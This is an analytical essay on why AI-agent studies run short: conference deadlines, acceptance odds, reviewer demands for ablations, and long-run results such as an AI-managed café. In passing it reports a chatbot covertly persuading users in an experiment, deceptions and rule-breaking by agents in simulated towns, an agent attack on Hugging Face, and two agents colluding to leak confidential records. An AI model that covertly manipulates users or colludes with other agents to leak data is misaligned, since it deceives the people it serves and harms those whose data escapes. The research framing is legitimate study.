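In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. The leaderboard averages five runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with about $15,500 (± $1,100), followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200 (± $2,100) and the older Claude Opus 4.7 with about $10,900 (± $1,200). The repeated runs show that the leader is well ahead and that the gap between the two Claude models is too small to rank them reliably. A study of long-term behaviour can therefore be a benchmark if time is simulated and the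 result is a single number. The score doesn't measure how the agent made its money, including whether it treated customers and suppliers honestly.

Time can't be simulated when the outcome depends on real customers. In spring 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona the lease, the budget and full control of a café in Stockholm. Two weeks later, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented it as a success. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

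A two-week study would have given a very different impression of the business from a six-month one. The decline doesn't necessarily mean Mona became a worse manager. Curious people may have visited once and not returned, and there was no similar café with a human manager to show how much of the decline was due to the AI. Testing the model by itself would not have revealed the early rush or the later decline, since both depended on how the public responded.

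### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The clearest example of a long study that found a smaller effect than short ones comes from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)*, people discussed political questions with either an AI or a skilled human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. Across nearly 20,000 conversations, the AI moved people's views about five points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. He argues that if AI were so persuasive in ordinary life, signs of it should be visible by now, and he finds none.

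In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

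Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Anyone who tested only the open conversation would have greatly overestimated what the covert chatbot could achieve in two months.

However, the eight-week chatbot also hid its purpose and had to wait for the subject to come up, while the single-conversation chatbot could argue its case openly from start to finish. No group received open persuasion for eight weeks or had a single covert conversation, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to time. Whatever the cause of the gap, Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to openly persuasive conversations probably exaggerate the threat to democracy, because chatbots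 can't force people to sit through them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI (2025)* measured people's opinions again a month after they had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. If a shift of 0.36 standard deviations faded at the same rate, 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would be left after a month, still about four times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The two experiments used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but fading alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

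The eight-week study also had far more statistical power than its length might suggest, because each of its participants had a separate history. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the standard error of a simple comparison between two groups would be

√(1/1050 + 1/1050) ≈ 0.044 standard deviations

The measured effect of covert persuasion is smaller than that, so on this calculation it could be zero, although adjusting for people's earlier views would make the estimate more precise. An effect as large as that of the open conversation would be about eight standard errors from zero, so the researchers would almost certainly have detected it.

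## How deadlines and short appointments limit the length of a study

Researchers who want to follow an AI system for weeks or months have to fit the work around conference deadlines and, often, a fixed-term job. The conference calendar mainly limits what they can add to a paper after submitting it. The need to publish before their next job application affects which projects they start.

### The NeurIPS 2026 calendar

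The table combines the dates NeurIPS set for its 2026 meeting, the schedule in its reviewing guidelines, and the cut-off for competing work in its handbook.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Work that appears online after this date counts as contemporaneous |
| 4 May | Abstracts due |
| 6 May | Full papers due |
| 29 May to 25 June | Reviewers write their reviews |
| 22 July | Authors receive the reviews |
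| 22 to 27 July | Authors write their first responses |
| 27 July to 3 August | Authors, reviewers and area chairs discuss the paper |
| 3 to 10 August | Reviewers and area chairs confer without the authors |
| 24 September | Authors learn the decision |
| 6 to 13 December | The conference meets in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris |

NeurIPS authors had 12 days between receiving the reviews and the end of the discussion, and the conference's July newsletter confirmed that they could post additional results until 3 August (NeurIPS, 2026). In that time, a team could repeat a one-day test of a model a dozen times in a row. Emergence AI's simulated towns ran for 15 days, so a team that began such a run on the day the reviews arrived would finish on 6 August, three days too late. An eight-week persuasion experiment begun the same day would end on 16 September, just before the decisions but more than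 six weeks after authors had to stop responding. More money would pay for many copies of a town at once, but each copy would still take 15 days unless the researchers could speed up the simulation.

Authors also have little room to present results from a long run when they respond to reviewers. They get 10,000 characters per review, although the newsletter allowed them to post further comments. They can't upload files, and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* required all supplementary material by 6 May. The result of a one-day test fits in a sentence, but the evidence from a long run may be a log that reviewers would have to read.

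In the review form in their handbook, the NeurIPS organisers warn reviewers that authors may lack the computing power for significant experiments in a short period. Area chairs must tell authors which concerns matter most and which requests are unreasonable. If they judge a concern valid but too large to resolve in the discussion, they encourage the authors to revise the paper and submit it elsewhere. So when a reviewer asks for a second 15-day run, one area chair might dismiss the request as unreasonable, while another might agree that a single run is too little evidence, and then the authors can't address the concern until the next conference.

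*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) explains why authors couldn't respond when an area chair raised a new issue late in the process. Extending the discussion to give everyone that chance would have added weeks to the schedule and disrupted planning for a meeting with fixed dates.

Authors can partly avoid the problem by anticipating what reviewers will request. There were 77 days between the submission deadline and the release of the reviews, enough for five consecutive 15-day runs. A team that expected reviewers to ask for a repeat could start one on 7 May and report the result in July. It would have to pay for a run that reviewers might not ask for, and the decision would still rest on the original paper. The early run also wouldn't help if reviewers asked for something the team hadn't foreseen, such as a different model or a town without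 the voting rule.

### Competing work and the 1 March rule

Another risk of a long project is that someone else publishes before it is submitted. Under the handbook's rule, reviewers generally should not reject a paper because it compares poorly with work that appeared online after 1 March. Preprints count the same as published papers. Authors still have to cite later work and compare their results with it where feasible.

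The rule protects the last 66 days before the deadline. Researchers who can plan, run and write up a study in nine weeks are covered from start to finish. A three-month project is exposed for about 23 days, and a twelve-month project for about 299. If competing papers appeared at random at an average rate of one every two years, the chance of at least one during the exposed period would be

three-month project: 1 − e^(−0.5 × 23/365) ≈ 3%

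twelve-month project: 1 − e^(−0.5 × 299/365) ≈ 34%

Using the same rate of being beaten to publication for both projects probably overstates the risk to the long one. If few people run year-long studies of AI systems, few will publish the same study first. But a long study is at greater risk if a rival can answer its question with a quick experiment, or if a new model makes the question look dated. The 1 March rule reduces the risk from competing papers for everyone, but it covers a larger share of a short project's duration.

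### One acceptance for every four submissions

The conferences are growing fast, but their acceptance rates have barely changed. The table's 2026 figures come from ICLR (2026) and, for ICML, from Kim and colleagues. The NeurIPS figures come from the conference's 2025 chairs, and the ICML 2025 figures come from RIKEN AIP (2025), a Japanese research centre that reports its own researchers' acceptances.

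| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

ICLR had 11,603 submissions in 2025, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), and its total rose by 68% in a year. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) puts ICLR's acceptance rate between 26% and 33% in every year from 2017 to 2025. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, up 42%, as Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) report in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*.

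These rates depend on which submissions the conferences count. ICLR's 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew. ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that received a decision. The lower figure is more useful to authors choosing a project, because they don't yet know whether they will withdraw.

Zhong (2026) argues in *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* that limited venue space forces conferences to reject good papers, and points to senior area chairs at NeurIPS who objected publicly. The 2025 chairs reply that they accepted well under the number of papers the venue could hold, and that space played a negligible role. Whoever is right, an average submission has had roughly a one-in-four chance of acceptance even as the number of submissions doubled, so an author who wants better odds has to submit better papers or more of them.

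### When two committees judge the same papers

The benefit of writing a better paper depends on how reliably reviewers recognise better work. NeurIPS has tested this twice by giving a sample of submissions to two independent committees.

In 2014, two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on 43 of them (26%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that they agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. Two committees choosing at random would have agreed on 23.5%. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and Arbuzov and colleagues give an overlap of 49%. Agreement on the most prominent papers was much lower. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks and highlighted posters and the other chose 25, but only three papers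 were on both lists.

The experiments measured whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right. The results show that a good paper can easily be rejected by chance, but not whether reviewers judge long studies fairly, because two committees that both disliked papers with few runs would agree to reject them.

Luck in peer review matters to anyone deciding how long a project should be. When decisions are noisy, submitting more papers becomes more attractive, because each one is another chance of acceptance. If reviewers ranked papers perfectly, a researcher with four mediocre papers would receive four rejections and could succeed only by doing better work.

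Arbuzov and colleagues built a simulation of review that reproduces the overlap in both experiments. It ranks papers by quality, defined as whatever reviewers' judgements have in common, including any shared prejudice. A paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% of submissions has a 74% chance of acceptance. The chance is 51% for a paper between the top 10% and the top 25%, and 5% for one in the bottom half. These percentages describe simulated review, but they allow a rough comparison between one ambitious project and several modest ones.

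### Four short projects or one long one

Consider a researcher with a year to spend, who can do four three-month projects or one twelve-month project. Assume that all the papers are equally good, that the conference accepts each with a probability of 24.5%, that the decisions are independent, and that the researcher submits each paper once. The chance of at least one acceptance from the four short projects is

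1 − (1 − 0.245)^4 = 1 − 0.755^4 ≈ 67.5%

The long project has a 24.5% chance of producing an accepted paper. The four short projects have a slightly higher chance, about 25%, of producing two or more. On average, the four short projects produce 0.98 accepted papers and the long one produces 0.245.

The assumption of equal quality is the least realistic. A year's work ought to produce a better paper than three months' work, and the long paper would need a 67.5% chance of acceptance to match the short projects. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper in the top 3–10% of submissions has a slightly higher chance than that. So a researcher who needs only one publication is no worse off choosing the long project if nine extra months lift an average paper into roughly the top tenth of submissions, which is difficult but possible.

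A researcher who can already write good papers quickly has less reason to take on the long project. If all four short papers fall in the 10–25% band, the chance of at least one acceptance is about 94%, and the average yield is two papers. No single paper can match that yield, however good it is. The better choice depends heavily on whether employers count papers or read a candidate's best one, in which case they might prefer the long study.

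The four decisions also aren't independent, since one person wrote all four papers. Someone whose first paper is rejected for poor writing or an unfashionable subject may have the next one rejected for the same reason. In the extreme case, the conference accepts all four papers or none, and four projects are no safer than one. The advantage of the short projects is therefore somewhere between zero and the 43 percentage points in the example.

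The example also assumes that a project takes up all of a researcher's time until it ends, which is most accurate for studies that need constant supervision. An AI agent can run a shop for a month while its researchers write another paper, and a survey team that returns to its participants after a year is free for most of the time in between. A year-long study that takes one day a week leaves room for three short projects and part of a fourth.

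### Trying again after a rejection

Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. In recent years, ICML's deadline has fallen around the end of January, NeurIPS's in May and ICLR's around the end of September, so a paper can go through three reviews in about a year. If each review gives an independent 24.5% chance, the figures become:

| Submissions allowed per paper | At least one acceptance from four short projects | Acceptance of one long project |
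|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 43.0% |
| 3 | 96.6% | 57.0% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 81.5% |

Resubmitting rejected papers closes much of the gap for a researcher who needs a single publication. With one submission per paper, the short projects have 2.8 times the long project's chance of producing at least one publication, but with up to six submissions they have only 1.2 times the chance. The short projects still produce four times as many papers, however often each is resubmitted.

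A rejected paper is probably weaker than average, however, so its second submission is unlikely to have the same odds as its first. The 2014 experiment allows a rough estimate of the second submission's odds. If the 43 disagreements were evenly split and the committees shared half of their acceptances, each committee accepted about 43 of the 166 papers. Of the 123 or so that one committee rejected, the other accepted about 21.5, or 17.5%. With that figure, the long project's chance of acceptance after two submissions falls from 43% to about 38%, and the short projects' chance of at least one acceptance falls from 89% to about 85%.

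Real resubmissions differ from this experiment because authors can improve the paper between attempts and because the paper becomes less novel over time. For a long study, the months after a rejection are enough time for the second run that reviewers wanted. But Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, contend that a first rejection often leaves a paper without enough novelty for the next conference. They present this as common knowledge and don't count how often it happens. Zhong sees the opposite problem, that authors face no immediate penalty for resubmitting rejected work with critical flaws.

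New limits on submissions could encourage longer studies, but those at ICLR seem likely to affect few researchers. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, a new ICLR rule for 2027 allows newcomers, meaning people with no earlier paper at a major venue, a single submission without a qualified reviewer as co-author. In their simulation, the rule blocked only 3.6% of submissions. A group of newcomers limited to one paper would have good reason to make it their best, but a newcomer with a qualified co-author avoids the limit. ICLR also set a limit of 20 papers per author, which is too high to make anyone choose between one long project and four short ones. By ICLR's own count, it would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors in the previous cycle.

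### Supervisors, students and fellows

In machine learning, a long study is a greater risk for the first author, who has usually done most of the work, than for the last author, who is often the supervisor. Zhong reports that the busiest last author had 34 submissions to ICLR 2025 and the fiftieth busiest had 11, while the busiest first author had seven and the fiftieth busiest had three.

At the odds in the example, a supervisor with 11 submissions has a 95.5% chance of at least one acceptance. If one of the supervisor's students does one long study instead of four short ones, leaving eight submissions, the supervisor's chance falls to 89.4%, while the student's falls from 67.5% to 24.5%. Long studies are therefore much riskier for the students who would carry them out than for their supervisors. Supervisors could reduce that risk by making the student a co-author on the group's shorter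 papers, although this helps less where the student needs a first-author paper.

Chen and colleagues divide the number of AI publications by the number of AI faculty, with fractional counts for faculty who work in several fields. The rate more than doubled in a decade to over 4.5 papers a year, more than twice the rate in other areas of computer science, and they project more than six a year by 2030. Students and other co-authors do much of the work on these papers, so a typical researcher doesn't necessarily finish one every 12 weeks. ICML 2026 accepted one paper for about every 12 authors who submitted. Those authors also publish elsewhere, but most clearly publish far fewer than 4.5 papers a year at this conference alone.

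Rising output per faculty member is equally consistent with shorter projects, bigger research groups, longer author lists and better tools. To separate these explanations, someone would have to measure how long projects take. Chen and colleagues state that AI research projects now often last under seven months, but they discuss this trend conceptually and don't measure it.

Other evidence comes from researchers' own accounts. Chen and colleagues analysed 405 Reddit discussions about conferences and classified more than 71% as negative. About 35% contained words related to mental health, such as "anxiety" and "burnout". People with complaints are more likely to post, so these percentages may not hold for researchers in general. They also don't measure whether anyone dropped a long project. The doctoral student quoted earlier did describe giving up year-long problems, though he blamed other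 pressures.

Formal requirements are easier to check, and at least one leaves room for long studies. The Technion requires one first-author conference paper, so a student with four years could spend one year on a single study and another on three attempts to publish it, and still have two years left. Under this rule, a year-long study is quite reasonable early in a doctorate but risky near the end. Informal expectations may be higher, especially for students who want academic jobs, and a student who needs four papers by graduation faces something closer to the arithmetic above.

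Short appointments limit the length of a study more than deadlines do. In 2026, NeurIPS decisions came 141 days after the submission deadline. A research fellow on a six-month contract who wants a decision before it ends therefore has to submit within about 41 days of starting. That is enough time for a 15-day run if the design is ready on the first day and nothing goes wrong. On a three-month contract, even a paper submitted on the first day wouldn't get a decision in time. A one-year contract leaves about seven months for research if its start date fits the conference's submission deadline.

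A supervisor's recommendation, or a preprint despite its limited formal credit, may be enough for a fellow to get the next job before a conference decides on the paper, and the fellow can finish the paper after the contract ends. However, a fellow who leaves may lose access to the agents, the computing budget or the participants, and a long study needs all of these for longer. The length of the appointment would therefore limit such a study even if conferences had no submission deadlines.

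### Deadlines that help people finish

Deadlines also help long projects, which are easy to extend or abandon, by giving teams a reason to stop collecting data and write. In the social science programme described earlier, researchers left many null results unwritten, which suggests how much work can be lost without a deadline. A conference deadline might have led them to write up some of those results, though researchers who expect a rejection may not write the paper even with a deadline.

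Deadlines are also frequent enough that missing one is rarely a serious setback. One of the three conferences has a deadline about every four months, so a finished study waits two months on average, whether it took a week or a year. The wait for reviews doesn't depend on the study's length either, so it takes up a larger share of the total time for a short study. At NeurIPS, the 141-day wait is 95% of the time from start to decision for a one-week study and 28% for a one-year study.

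Letting a deadline determine how long a study runs can change its conclusion. A team that had stopped Emergence AI's Claude town after nine days to meet a deadline would have missed every deception the classifier flagged, and its data would have contained no sign of them. A benchmark team that runs out of time usually tests fewer tasks or models, and readers can see what is missing. Researchers running long studies can protect themselves by fixing the length of the run in advance and choosing the conference afterwards, or by using one of the journals that, as NeurIPS notes, accept papers on a rolling schedule.

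### Publishing a long study in stages

A team could publish the first month of a year-long study as one paper and the full year as another. A fellow on a short appointment would then have a paper before leaving, reviewers could comment while the team can still change the design, and the first paper's date would establish the team's priority if rivals published similar work later. NeurIPS has a category called Concept & Feasibility for promising but risky ideas with preliminary results, though it warns that the standard for acceptance is high.

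The rules on overlapping papers limit this approach. NeurIPS treats any other archival submission by an overlapping set of authors as prior work, and it may reject both papers if one would make the other too incremental. It calls the submission of very similar papers "thin slicing". Each stage therefore has to contribute something new. NeurIPS does allow authors to present early results at a non-archival workshop, whose papers don't count as formal publications, and submit the same work to the conference. For 2026 it suggested that workshops take contributions until 29 August, almost four months after the main deadline. But a workshop paper may count for less in a job application.

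Staged publication can also distort the record. Suppose two teams each publish a paper after one month and continue their studies for a year. The first team finds that its AI system's behaviour has changed completely, so its second paper is obviously new. The second team finds no change. That result would help anyone deciding whether short tests are enough, but a reviewer could fairly call the paper incremental. If only the first team publishes its follow-up, readers will conclude that AI systems change over time more often than they do. A team can reduce this problem by announcing the full schedule in its first paper, so that readers know when a follow-up is missing.

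## What reviewers ask for: baselines, ablations and model comparisons

Authors can't repeat a month-long experiment while they answer reviews, so a long study's chances depend partly on what reviewers ask for. Authors can improve the writing or do another analysis of the existing data whatever the study's length, but only a short experiment can be run again in that time with a different model or without one component. Several research teams have sorted reviewers' criticisms into types, mostly using ICLR's public archive, and most of them had a language model do the sorting.

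### What ICLR reviewers criticise

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, collected more than 74,000 reviews of over 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each weakness that reviewers mentioned in a sample of 4,000 papers, with categories that two of the researchers had developed by reading reviews. Complaints about novelty were most strongly associated with a paper's score, followed by complaints about experiments. The most common complaints about experiments were weak or missing baselines, too few datasets or too narrow a domain, missing ablations and poor reproducibility.

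Reviewers' criticisms have changed. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to split ICLR reviews into separate criticisms and sort them by type.

| Type of criticism | Share in 2020–22 | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 24% | 10% |
| Typing errors | 6% | 1% |
| Scope of the experiments | 13% | 18% |
| Statistical rigour | 2% | 7% |

The average review contained about seven and a half criticisms in both periods, so requests about experiments grew in number as well as share. Criticisms of scope rose from about 1.0 to 1.3 per review, and criticisms of statistical rigour from about 0.15 to 0.5. Authors with three reviewers can now expect about four criticisms of scope and one or two of rigour, though some will overlap.

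The reviewers themselves may not have become more demanding. A detector flagged 62.7% of the 2027 reviews as written or edited by a language model, and almost none of the earlier ones. Reviewers who use a model may be passing on the complaints it tends to produce. ICLR also changed its review form. In 2027 it asked reviewers for "critical weaknesses", which gave them less reason to list typing errors. Gusev checked the model's extracted criticisms against passages that people had marked, but that check didn't cover the categories. Authors still have to answer a request for more experiments, whether a person or a model wrote it.

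### Requests for ablations

Abramovich and Chechik (2025) built *AblationBench* to test whether AI models could suggest ablations like those that reviewers propose. They started with about 89,100 reviews of 22,800 ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025. Nearly half of the submissions had at least one review that mentioned ablations. Some of these reviewers may only have praised ablations already in the paper, so they used a language model to select the reviews that proposed specific new ones. That left 5,960 papers, about a quarter of the submissions.

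Authors usually follow these suggestions. In a sample of 50 papers, authors accepted the suggested ablations in 41 cases and added them during the discussion or in a later version. Most of the requests must therefore have been practical. They were less certainly useful, because an author who wants a paper accepted has good reason to run a pointless experiment if it takes only a day.

Some requests seem careless. In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) studied reviews of papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. GPT-4 extracted passages in which reviewers seemed to dismiss a paper on superficial grounds, and people with reviewing experience labelled 500 of them. The most common fault they found was asking for extra experiments without proper justification. Because GPT-4 had picked out passages that seemed suspect, the study can't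 show what proportion of all requests are unjustified.

Researchers disagree about whether open reviewing forces them to run unnecessary analyses or experiments during the discussion. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, about 33% agreed that it does and about 29% disagreed. In the comments, 36 people wrote that ICLR's discussion created extra stress or work, but they mostly blamed its many rounds of replies rather than its openness.

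Reviewers can also ask for experiments too late for authors to provide them. In *Want Better ML Reviews?*, Zhong describes a paper that divided its reviewers. Two opposed it because it lacked certain experiments, which they requested only after the authors could no longer reply. Zhong thought the suggestions had merit but objected to the timing. For a long study, even a request made on the first day of the discussion can be impossible to meet.

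### How much a new experiment can change

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers. Problems of execution, such as missing baselines, weak evidence or unclear writing, accounted for 48% of the rejections. Problems with the idea, such as a lack of novelty, accounted for 35%, and the other 17% involved both.

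They then built an AI system that edits a paper's code, runs new experiments and rewrites the text. They tried it on 30 ICLR papers, of which 25 had been rejected and five narrowly accepted. An AI reviewer judged the results. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea. Five rounds of revision took about nine hours on one graphics processor and cost about $65 per paper.

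Nine hours fits easily into a rebuttal period. But Vats and colleagues chose only papers with public code whose experiments could run on a single processor, so they showed that adding experiments takes little compute when the original ones needed little. Repeating a 15-day simulation would still take the same system 15 days.

How much this hurts a long study depends on how often authors' responses change the outcome. In 2025, reviewers raised the average score of about half of the ICLR papers after hearing from the authors. According to Kargaran and colleagues, the conference accepted 56% of those papers, compared with 8% of those whose scores stayed the same. By their figures, about 88% of accepted papers had risen in score. These numbers exaggerate the effect of the responses, since a good paper is more likely both to gain points and to be accepted anyway.

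Rankings are a better guide than scores, because a score increase shared by every paper doesn't improve any paper's chances. Nearly 20% of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the responses had dropped out of it afterwards. A long study risks losing its place if its authors can't add experiments, but most papers with strong first reviews keep theirs. The risk is greatest for borderline papers.

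Authors can also answer with evidence they already have. Kargaran and colleagues found that a higher score was more likely to follow a response backed by evidence than a vague defence, although the reviewer's initial score was more strongly associated with the outcome than either kind of response. They counted new tables, deeper analysis, technical details and citations as evidence, as well as new experiments. A long study often produces more data than fits in the paper. If a reviewer of Emergence World had asked which agents committed the crimes in the mixed town, its researchers could have found the answer in their records in an afternoon.

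### What an ablation identifies

Suppose an agent with memory completes 60% of a set of tasks. Its developers switch off the memory, keep the model, instructions and tasks the same, and find that the agent completes 45%. Unless the difference of 15 percentage points is due to chance, they can attribute it to the memory. The 60% result alone would not show whether the memory helped.

This is a strong defence of reviewers who ask for ablations, and it applies to long studies too. For example, the Grok agents' rule-breaking dropped sharply in the mixed town, and their roles there were one of several possible causes. A reviewer could reasonably ask for another mixed town in which the Grok agents had different roles, and the outcome could change how readers interpret the drop.

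Ablations can also work well on systems with several agents. *PublicAgent* (2025) presents a system in which four specialist agents clarify a question, find public data, analyse the data and write a report. The researchers removed one specialist at a time and let a coordinating agent do its work. Across five language models, judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the complete system to the one without the analysis agent in 76% to 100% of comparisons. This shows that the specialist analyses data better than the coordinator. The comparison is easy to interpret because each question starts afresh and each specialist has a separate job.

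Removing an agent from a simulated town can also change which proposals the remaining agents can pass. In Emergence World, a proposal needed 70% of the vote. If all ten agents vote, three opponents can't block a proposal that the other seven support, but if one supporter is removed, the same three can block it. Researchers therefore can't tell from this one comparison whether a different outcome came from the loss of the agent itself or from the shift in voting power.

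The timing of the removal also matters. If researchers switch off an agent's memory on the first day, they learn how the system develops without it. Switching it off on the tenth day is a different experiment, because the other agents still remember what this one did and the effects of its earlier actions remain. A reviewer who only asks researchers to "ablate the memory" hasn't specified which experiment they want.

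### When one component's effect depends on the others

An ordinary ablation study of k components needs k + 1 conditions, which are the complete system and k versions that each leave out one component. This is enough if each component has the same effect whatever else is present. To check that assumption fully, researchers need to test all 2^k combinations, which for five components means 32 conditions instead of six.

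In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model: tools, memory, planning, step-by-step reasoning and reflection (the model evaluating its own work). The table shows how reflection affected the scores of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that require several facts. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over ten repetitions.

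| What the agent already has | Score without reflection | Score with reflection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 | 0.193 | −0.040 |
| Tools and reasoning | 0.215 | 0.220 | +0.005 |
| Tools, reasoning, planning and memory | 0.181 | 0.177 | −0.004 |

A researcher who removed reflection from the complete agent would conclude that it makes almost no difference, but adding it to the agent that had only tools clearly hurt performance. The effect also depends on the model. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, adding reflection to the tools-only agent raised the score by 0.072, although Liu ran that comparison only once.

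Ordinary ablations can still be useful despite these interactions. Liu found that a formula which gives each component one fixed effect explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 average scores. Adding a term for every pair of components made the formula worse at predicting combinations not used to fit it. Much of the good fit probably comes from tools, since agents with tools averaged 0.204 and agents without them 0.043. Still, for this agent and benchmark, studying the components separately would have revealed most of what mattered.

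Researchers can also test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), the researchers had four components and tested eight of the 16 combinations. Write +1 for a component that is on and −1 for one that is off, and let the fourth component's setting be the product of the other three:

D = A × B × C

With this design, the researchers can estimate each component's average effect without confusing it with the effect of any pair. But they can't tell some pairs' effects apart. A × B equals C × D in all eight combinations, so an effect of having A and B together looks exactly like an effect of having C and D together.

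The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents in a population. With ten agents, an ordinary ablation study needs 11 towns, one complete and ten with a single agent removed. Testing the removal of each pair as well brings the total to 56, and testing every combination of present and absent agents takes 1,024. Keeping all ten agents and trying every assignment of four models to them would take 4^10 towns, or about a million, while Emergence AI reported five.

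### Two agents that are harmless alone

The most important interaction for safety is one in which agents together can cause harm that none of them could cause alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that this can happen. The smallest case involves three capabilities, a forbidden one and the two it requires.

Suppose a company has two agents. One can read confidential customer records but can't send anything outside the company. The other can send messages to anyone but can't read the records. The two agents can talk to each other.

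| Agents present | Can the records leak? |
|---|---|
| Neither | No |
| Only the reader | No |
| Only the sender | No |
| Both | Yes |

Tests of each agent alone would find that neither can leak the records, and both results would be correct. Write 1 for a leak and 0 for no leak. The interaction is the outcome with both agents, minus the outcomes with each one alone, plus the outcome with neither:

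1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

The leak occurs only when the two agents are combined. An ablation that starts from the complete system reveals the problem, because removing either agent prevents the leak. But each removal appears to account for the entire leak, so adding the two effects counts it twice. It would be a mistake to conclude that one agent alone is responsible.

If each agent can both read and send the records, removing either one won't prevent the leak, because the other can still leak them. A researcher who removed one agent at a time and checked only whether the leak still occurred would conclude that neither agent matters. Large groups can have this problem too. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and removing any one of them would probably have made little difference.

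The proof shows that safe agents can form an unsafe group, but not how often they do. In this example, listing what each agent can read and send would reveal the danger without an experiment. Experiments matter more when nobody knows in advance which capabilities combine, or whether agents that could cause harm together would do so.

### Chance events early in a run

In a benchmark with 1,000 separate tasks, a lucky guess on one task doesn't affect the next, so luck largely averages out. In a town of interacting agents, a chance event early on can change everything that follows. For example, if one agent punches another on the first day, the victim may hit back and their friends may take sides.

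Suppose a town is equally likely to become peaceful or fall into a feud, depending on what happens on the first day, and the agents' memory has no effect on the outcome. A team runs one town with memory and one without. Half the time, the two towns will turn out differently. In a quarter of cases the team will conclude that memory causes feuds, and in another quarter that it prevents them. Longer runs wouldn't help, because the first day determines how each town turns out.

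An ablation of an interacting system therefore needs repeated runs of each condition to isolate a cause. A reviewer who asks for a single extra run without some component may be asking for 15 more days of work that will show very little about that component's effect.

### More models or longer runs

Many of reviewers' requests are for more models, more datasets or more realistic tests, which doesn't fit neatly with the claim that they prefer studies of a single model. The categories Kargaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o include small-scale experiments without real-world validation, poor generalisation and purely synthetic data. A reviewer with these concerns might welcome a month-long deployment with real customers.

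Testing more models doesn't make a study a multi-system study. If a reviewer asks for four more models and the authors test each one separately, the paper contains five single-model studies. The extra tests are easy to add when each takes a day, since they can run at the same time. But if the study runs a simulated town for 15 days, each extra model needs another 15-day run, which can't finish before the discussion period ends.

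Authors who expect requests for more models and more repetitions may shorten each run to stay within a fixed budget, even if no reviewer objects to long runs. Emergence AI reported on five simulated towns, which ran for 75 days in total. Its researchers could have run each town three times within the same total by stopping every run after five days. But the classifier flagged the first deception in the Claude town on the tenth day, so all 15 runs might have ended too early to find any.

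It is unclear how often reviewers ask for longer runs, because neither Kargaran and colleagues nor Gusev has a category for duration. A request to run an experiment for another month would probably count as a criticism of its scope, as would a request for another dataset. Gusev has released the extracted criticisms, so someone could count the requests for longer runs and the requests for more models and compare the two.

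Acceptance rates are only a rough check on whether reviewers are harder on research about interacting systems. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers by topic. Among ten fast-growing topics, papers on language-model agents had the lowest acceptance rate in both 2025 (29.9%) and 2026 (26.1%). But the 2026 rate was close to the conference's overall 27.4%, and the topic includes many papers that test a single agent on a benchmark.

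A better comparison would match long and short studies on the same topic. Matching them by score alone would not be enough, because among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, acceptance rates typically differed by about six percentage points between two topics. Xu and colleagues can't tell whether area chairs had good reasons for these differences.

### Shared benchmarks and what their scores can support

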